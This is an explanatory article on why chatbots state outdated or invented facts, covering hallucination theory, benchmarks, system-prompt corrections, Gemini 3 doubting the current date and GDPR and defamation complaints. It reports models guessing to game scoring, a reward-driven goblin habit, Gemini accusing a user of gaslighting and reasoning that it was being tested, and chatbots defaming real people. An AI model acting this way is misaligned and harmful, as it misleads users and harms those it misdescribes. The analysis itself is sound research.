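where *s* is the share of statements that appear once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns and how often the statements occur. For *s* = 20%, *N* = 100 million and δ = 0, the subtracted terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18.0%. With only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about *s*. At 100 million statements its maximum would be 20.1%, so in this simplified setting the share of facts seen once almost fixes the error rate.

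The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable for chatbots. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so δ is large and the bound is uninformative. Base models tend to be well calibrated because ordinary pretraining rewards calibration, but later chat training can change this. An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out both prompts and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of its bounds also becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless a further assumption is added.

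Chat training could teach models to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to score well should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

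They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline. With 95% confidence, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

This account explains invented birthdays, citations and dissertation titles better than leftover knowledge does. It explains stale answers much less well, because the theorem assumes error-free training data. Kalai and colleagues mention separately that models copy mistakes from their training data, but do not analyse this formally. NEDA's helpline is also nearly the opposite of a fact seen once, since websites repeated it for two decades. A model that assigns it a probability of 99% would pass a 90% threshold and still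 give the outdated answer. Elbadry and colleagues found that uncertainty hardly helps to identify outdated facts, which suggests that this problem is common.

Missing knowledge can still contribute to a stale answer. News of the Alliance taking over NEDA's number may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it well. Without the new fact, the model would answer wrongly, and its best guess would be the old fact it still stores. If so, a correction in the prompt should usually work because it supplies the missing fact, and it does work on most direct questions.

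### Stored but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, challenge the idea that missing knowledge explains most errors in the best models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text leading up to the answer and had it continue the text or answer a question about it. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, two might ask where Oasis played its first show, and two might ask which band played its first show at that venue.

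GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly, and still could not recall 11% to 12% when allowed to reason first. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly as many facts about rare subjects as about popular ones (94.5% and 99.5%), but it recalled far fewer of them (63.3% and 84.6%).

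The result doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, and developers probably give it a lot of weight in training, so the test leaves out many obscure facts that a model may have seen once or never. Small models also lacked far more facts, with 85% missing from the smallest Gemma 3. But the result shows that a model can give a wrong answer while storing the right one, and that the rarity of a fact can affect recall more than storage.

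Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change, so they didn't test outdated answers. If their finding also applies to such facts, a model may have stored both the closure of NEDA's helpline and the Alliance's role but recall the old recommendation much more easily. In their tests, models designed for reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. A user who asks such a model to think again might therefore get the newer fact, provided it is in the training data.

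Finetuning a model on the new fact isn't a simple solution. Gekhman and colleagues studied in 2024 whether finetuning on new knowledge encourages hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as hallucination first decreasing and then increasing as training continued. Calderon and colleagues cite that study and a 2026 paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the possibility that later training interferes with a model's use of what it learned earlier. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with invented facts are consistent with that possibility. A system-prompt correction avoids this particular risk because it involves no further training.

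### How many errors are outdated and how many invented

Recent benchmarks separate wrong answers from refusals, which makes guessing easier to detect. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave answers that matched the subject 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma only about 3%. Declining also has a drawback, since GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each left about half the questions unanswered.

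*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which models answer factual questions without search tools and are penalised for wrong answers but not for refusals. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

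The scores have since risen a lot. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. About 12% of its answers must therefore have been wrong, and it answered the remaining 9% or so partly correctly or declined to answer. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among responses that aren't fully correct. Claude Fable 5.2's rate was over 50%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest, at 4%.

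In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a best accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. The newer version removed questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the improvement in accuracy.

None of these figures measures how many of the wrong answers were once true. AA-Omniscience marks answers against authoritative sources, so it counts both outdated and invented answers as wrong. KGHaluBench also uses a single category for hallucinated answers. Researchers could separate outdated answers from invented ones by checking each wrong answer against dated records, as Elbadry and colleagues did.

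Experiments with corrections give a rough idea, in a narrower setting, of how often a failure repeats the old fact. With Zhao and colleagues' notes, Qwen3-8B failed to answer 31% of multi-step questions correctly, and about a fifth of those failures gave the old answer. In *When Facts Change*, the old answer made up a little over a third of GPT-OSS-120B's failures on direct questions it had first got wrong. The other failures, which were the majority in both experiments, weren't necessarily inventions. The proportions in ordinary conversations could be quite different, because both experiments deliberately asked about facts that had changed.

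To measure how much leftover knowledge contributes, researchers would need to keep the correction the same and vary whether the model had stored the old fact. Zhao and colleagues came close by grouping questions according to whether a model gave the old answer without the note, then comparing the two groups. In five of the ten combinations of model and dataset, models adopted the note's answer 14.8 to 28.6 percentage points less often when they had stored the old fact. The other five showed no clear difference. However, the two groups contained different questions, which may also have differed in other ways, such as how well known their subjects were.

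A more direct experiment would train one copy of a model on documents containing an outdated fact and another copy on an equal number of unrelated documents, since further training can itself affect hallucination. Researchers would then give both copies the same correction and ask the same questions, including some that the correction doesn't directly answer. If leftover knowledge causes the errors, the copy that learned the old fact should make more of them. If missing knowledge is the main cause, both copies should be wrong about equally often, but the copy without the old fact would invent its answers.

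## What deployed chatbots and their system prompts show

Evidence from deployed chatbots is much less controlled than evidence from experiments, because it rarely includes the same model's answers with and without a correction. Companies publish some of their prompts and occasionally explain a fault, users post strange replies, and people harmed by false statements file complaints. These records show which errors caused trouble outside the laboratory and how companies responded.

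### A line about the US president

Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the result of the 2024 US election and adds that Donald Trump "is the current president of the United States". This passage was in the first version of the prompt, in February 2026, and was still there on 9 November. The same prompt gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2025, more than four months after the inauguration. As with the NEDA helpline, Anthropic was supplying a fact that the training data should already have covered.

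According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president. He attributes this to the training cutoff and the model's knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. If he is right, the error came partly from a true fact. A model trained on years of text calling "Trump won" a false claim, and only a few months of text about the new presidency, could mistake a correct statement for the old falsehood. Removing the fact would then be the wrong fix, because the model should still be able to say who won in 2020.

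The passage is missing from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), which gives a cutoff of January 2026. Willison attributes its removal to the later cutoff, which is plausible because the newer training data would include about a year of text describing Trump as president. But Anthropic did not drop every such line when it moved to a later cutoff. The table compares the versions of three prompts dated 9 November 2026.

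| Content of the prompt | Opus 4.6 (cutoff May 2025) | Opus 4.7 (cutoff January 2026) | Opus 5 (cutoff May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is president (since January 2025) | Yes | No | No |
| The NEDA helpline has closed (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Yes | No | Yes |

The helpline's closure is the earliest event in the table, yet it is the only one that all three prompts mention. This may be because less new text is written about it. Journalists write about the US president every day, whereas the closure of a helpline produces a few weeks of news and some edited web pages. Anthropic may also be more cautious about advice to people who are ill.

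The last row shows why it is risky to infer much from a deleted line. Willison presumed that Anthropic had dropped the instruction about "genuinely" and similar words from the 4.7 prompt because the new model no longer overused them. The prompt for the later Opus 5 includes the instruction again.

Published prompts record Anthropic's decisions but not the models' answers, so they can't confirm Willison's explanation. Outsiders could test it fairly cheaply because Opus 4.6 is still available through the API, which doesn't add the prompt used in Anthropic's apps. A researcher could ask the model who is president several hundred times, with and without the passage, and count the denials in each case.

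The passage will also go out of date, because it gives the day Trump took office but not the day his term ends, in January 2029. If Anthropic still used the same text after that, the prompt would add an outdated fact to every conversation.

### A notice about a suspended model

Claude Opus 5's prompt includes a longer correction about Anthropic. The company released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. In the correction, Anthropic lists these dates, explains that the events happened after the model's training data ended, and tells Claude to confirm the events if a user asks. It adds that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened".

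That addition makes sense because, under another part of the prompt, Opus 5 is supposed to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 unless it can search the web. Without an exception, users who asked about the export controls could expect a polite non-answer at best. In an August post, Willison (2026) interpreted the notice as a way to stop Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls.

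The model has no stored fact that contradicts the notice, because nobody had written about the suspension when training ended. If the model denied the suspension, it would be drawing on more general knowledge. Claude Fable 5 was probably absent from the training data or mentioned only as a rumour, and, based on that data, a government forcing an AI company to withdraw a model within days of its release would look unlikely. The problem is missing knowledge, which a prompt should be good at supplying. The prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 contain only the general rule and no such notice, although those models can't have learned about the suspension either.

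The notice is also better designed than the helpline sentence. It gives dates, links to a statement, explains why the model has no memory of the events, and has Claude look for newer information when it can. Wallat and colleagues found that adding the date and the knowledge cutoff helped some models accept true updates, which supports part of this design. But the prompt doesn't show whether Opus 5 had been denying the suspension, or whether it stopped after Anthropic added the notice.

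Anthropic has to keep such text current. In February, the Opus 4.6 prompt called that model Anthropic's most advanced. By November, it described Opus 4.6 as an earlier-generation model and listed Claude Fable 5.2 among the newest. The 30 October version had listed Fable 5.1 instead. Some outdated wording seems to have been missed. The November prompt for Opus 5 still calls the practice of passing some Fable users' queries to another model "very recent", although Fable 5 launched with that arrangement in June.

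### The goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that the company addressed with both a prompt and changes to training: a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit did not involve a false or outdated fact, but the case is informative because the article traces the habit from its source in training to the instruction that held it back.

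OpenAI first noticed the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Such mentions became more common with GPT-5.4, and staff found that they were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

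The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a scoring system rewards some outputs more than others. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. This was probably caused by a feedback loop in which some of the model's answers containing creatures became examples for further finetuning, which made the model mention creatures even more often. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's finetuning data, along with a surplus of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Behaviour learned under one system prompt can therefore spread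 to conversations without it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered out data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy option but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. When employees saw this in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to the tool's prompt to reduce the mentions.

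OpenAI then published a command for users who want to keep the goblins. The command copies Codex's instructions, deletes every line containing the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. The model's weights don't change. OpenAI thus treats the habit as one that the instruction suppresses and that returns when the instruction is removed.

The article doesn't report how often goblins appeared with and without the instruction, so it doesn't show how completely the instruction suppressed them. The instruction evidently names goblins, since the command finds it by searching for the word. In Rana's experiments, naming a forbidden word sometimes made a model more likely to use it. OpenAI published the article before it could report how the repaired training had affected a later model.

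An outdated fact would be harder to repair this way. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin" because the habit consisted of using particular words. Text that presents NEDA's helpline as open can be worded in many different ways, and no single reward is responsible for the outdated claim.

### Gemini 3 and the current date

The current date is probably the most common correction in system prompts. A model can't learn from its training data what day someone will use it, so companies supply the date at the start of a conversation. Anthropic gives the date as an example of the up-to-date information its prompts provide.

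Google's Gemini 3 sometimes rejected the current date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and told it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pretraining data went only up to 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting. The model kept dismissing his evidence of the date, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once it had access to search, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting a case of "temporal shock".

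Gemini 3's error was partly one of reasoning. There was some reason to doubt Karpathy's correction because it came from a user in the middle of a conversation, but the claim was plausible. People always use a model after its training has ended, often for a year or more, so a model that reasoned well about its situation would infer that the date was later than anything in its training data. Gemini 3 accepted the correction after searching, which fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that the same evidence had more effect in search results than elsewhere in the context.

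Users later reported a less visible form of the problem in Gemini 3 Pro, with search switched on and the correct date in the prompt. In February 2026, one user asked who led the US Department of War and got the right answer, Pete Hegseth. However, the model's displayed reasoning included a suspicion that the news results dated 2026 were satire or came from an alternate reality. When asked about the leading language models, it classed real ones such as GPT-5.2 as speculation. In another case, its reasoning treated the date in the prompt as further evidence that the situation was a test, before concluding that it should answer as though the search results were true.

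In these examples, outdated information still influenced the model but mostly stayed out of its final answers. A company that checked only those answers would have counted them as successes. The examples also show that a model can repeat the new information while treating it as part of a fiction, a failure that the direct-question experiments can't detect. For a factual question, this wastes little more than time. It could matter more if the model had to act on the information, for instance by booking something for a date it treated as imaginary.

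One person selected most of these examples, so they don't show how often models behave this way. The cause is also unknown, and the reasoning a model displays is not a complete record of what it computes. One guess is that training models to distrust suspicious text on web pages contributed. The reports end in February 2026, so they don't show whether later models such as Gemini 4 still do this.

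### When the prompt is out of date

A system prompt can also keep a model from using knowledge newer than the cutoff date the prompt gives. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and cited its system prompt as the source. The model then would not confidently state facts from after that date. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025, 14 months later.

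The text would be a prompt that OpenAI adds to every request, including API requests, and that outside developers don't write. Another user in the thread got the model to give news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. If both reports are accurate, the newer knowledge was in the weights and a mistaken line in the prompt kept some of it out of the answers.

This resembles the experiments in which Li, Wang and colleagues told models to forecast as if their knowledge had ended earlier, an instruction that also worked only in part. A company could unintentionally give its chatbot the same kind of instruction by updating the model's weights but leaving the old knowledge cutoff in the system prompt.

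The thread is limited as evidence because models are often wrong about their own cutoffs and may invent descriptions of hidden prompts. However, a second participant reproduced the behaviour and promised to raise it with the team, which makes a one-off invention less likely. A fair test would compare GPT-5.4's answers about events in early 2025 with and without the line. If OpenAI controls the prompt, only OpenAI could run that test.

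A post on Google's developer forum, *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, describes a model that restored outdated information while editing text. The user had asked a small Gemini model to remove filler words and fix punctuation in speech transcripts. The post reports that the model changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". The user tried three versions of the system prompt, one of which opened with a rule in capital letters against changing version numbers. The model complied in about one attempt out of three.

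Here the model replaced a current detail with an outdated one, the reverse of the leaflet problem, where it overlooked an outdated detail in a user's text. Nobody had asked it about Claude's version numbers, so a test of direct questions would have missed the error. A reader of the finished transcript could not tell that the speaker had said something else.

The user suspects that what the model learned in training overrode the prompt in a model of this size, but didn't test a larger one. The post also doesn't include the number of attempts the one-in-three figure is based on. The instructions were rules about editing and didn't state that the new versions existed. A line such as "Anthropic has released Claude Sonnet 5" might have worked better, because the model would have had less reason to treat the number as a transcription error.

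### False statements about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. People in Europe can invoke it when a chatbot gives false information about them. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has used it against OpenAI twice.

The first complaint, in April 2024, was about a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for the unnamed complainant, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. He asked OpenAI to correct it. OpenAI replied that a correction was technically impossible, according to a news report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and offered to filter or block the data on certain prompts instead. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (noyb, 2024) also quotes OpenAI as saying that factual accuracy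 in language models "remains an area of active research".

OpenAI could have put Schrems's correct date of birth in ChatGPT's system prompt, edited the model's weights or trained it further, so "impossible" is too strong if it means that the company could do nothing. The word is closer to the truth if it means that OpenAI could not guarantee the right answer to every question about his age. A company also could not put a line in the system prompt for each of the millions of people whom a chatbot might misdescribe.

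| Remedy | What it changes | When the false statement could return |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking certain prompts or replies | What reaches the user | A question or answer gets past the filter |
| Web search | The context | Search is off, or finds nothing useful |
| A line in the system prompt | The context | The product doesn't include the line |
| Finetuning or editing | The weights | Someone asks in an unexpected way, or later training undoes the change |

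Whether blocking counts as correcting depends partly on what the law is meant to protect. If its purpose is to stop people from reading a false date, a reliable filter achieves that. The GDPR also requires only "every reasonable step", and a company could argue that a filter is the reasonable step available. But in the terms used for outdated facts, a filter suppresses the false date without overriding it, so it doesn't supply the true date, which is what Schrems requested. A filter that reacts to a person's name may also suppress accurate information about that person.

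The second complaint shows why finding the data to correct can be difficult. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. But noyb (2025) points out in the complaint that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and that the ages it gave were about as far apart as those of his real sons.

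It is unclear how much of this came from stored knowledge. The model may have learned some true details about Holmen and filled the gaps with a familiar kind of crime story. It may also have gotten these details right by chance, since a Norwegian living in Trondheim with several children is not unusual. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that Holmen's earlier messages might have influenced the answer. The group responded that ChatGPT's memory of past chats had been off and that the story could be reproduced in other accounts, but had not shared evidence for the second claim.

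heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a case with a clearer origin, in which a chatbot presented a journalist as a criminal. He had reported on court cases for many years, so his name appears in text next to the crimes he covered. The model had probably stored this true association but got his role wrong. A correction could target that mistake by stating that he had covered the trials, whereas in Holmen's case there may be no particular mistake in the weights to target.

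The complaint asks Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, "fine-tune" the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen, and pay a fine. As with unlearning, a regulator could not be certain that fine-tuning had removed the murder story. If the story was a guess, the model had not stored it, so there was nothing to remove. The useful change would then be to make the model decline to answer when it has little information about a person.

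By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb accepted that this made a repeat less likely. According to heise online, the chatbot no longer produced the story. Search changes the model's context, so the story could have stopped appearing even if the weights had not changed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was still reviewing Holmen's case and researching ways to reduce hallucinations.

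A more basic legal question is whether an invented statement about someone is personal data. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Holmen's case looks strong by that standard, because the chatbot's answer used his full name and mixed the invention with real details. Jansen also distinguishes hallucinations from false statements that a model has copied from its training data. A law about accurate data fits copied errors more easily, because someone can identify the incorrect record.

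Regulators have been slow to respond, and none of three complaints about ChatGPT has yet led to a ruling on whether a block is enough. Austria's authority decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction over the birth-date complaint, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the case as pending more than two years after it was filed. The Irish commission also took the lead on Holmen's complaint in June 2025, according to noyb, and was still handling it in October 2026. Poland's regulator had been investigating a separate complaint since September 2023 and had not reached a decision by March 2025 (TechCrunch, 2025).

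### Starbuck's lawsuits

American plaintiffs have relied on defamation law, under which liability depends on what a company published and what it knew. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said he was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 without a court ruling and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

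Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 and is seeking $15 million. His allegations cover several generations of Google's chatbot. He says he complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard had linked him to a white supremacist, and that a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024, and he says he complained again that month. According to the suit, Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The suit lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools that he says are false, the first dated 14 August 2025.

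Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone they misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*, Reuters). It also pointed to its warnings that AI answers may be wrong. A Delaware judge, Adams (2026), rejected the request on 24 July 2026 in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

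At this stage, the court had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and decide only whether he could conceivably win, so that decision is not a finding that Google defamed anyone. For example, the court accepted a claim that false statements had reached 2,843,917 users, although the figure came from Google's own chatbot. A chatbot wouldn't normally have access to such a count, so the number may well be another hallucination. Claims Journal (2026) noted that Adams left the new legal questions about AI undecided.

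Adams did explain why complaints to a company matter. Starbuck is a public figure for the purposes of the motion, so he must prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A refusal to retract a false statement can help prove this. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an earlier Georgia case, OpenAI won after the exchange of evidence, partly because the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck says he had warned Google, but the court doesn't yet know what his letters contained or whether they mentioned the statements on his list.

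The list also bears on whether an old error persisted. Most of the statements give different accusers, crimes and dates, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday for Adam Kalai each time. But on four occasions in August 2025, Google's AI made the same claim as Meta's chatbot, that Starbuck was at the Capitol riot. By then, many news articles about the Meta suit had mentioned him alongside the riot. Google's models may have learned the association from coverage of his denial, just as the models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments learned claims from documents that were labelled false. Other explanations are possible, because the statements came from more than one Google product and Starbuck's prompts may have shaped them.

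If the chatbot invented most of the statements anew, correcting them one at a time would achieve little, because a prompt or filter that covered the claims in Starbuck's letters could still miss the next one. Google could block every answer about him, but that would also withhold accurate information about a public figure. The next stage of the case may reveal what Google did after each complaint, including whether it tried a filter, a prompt or further training.
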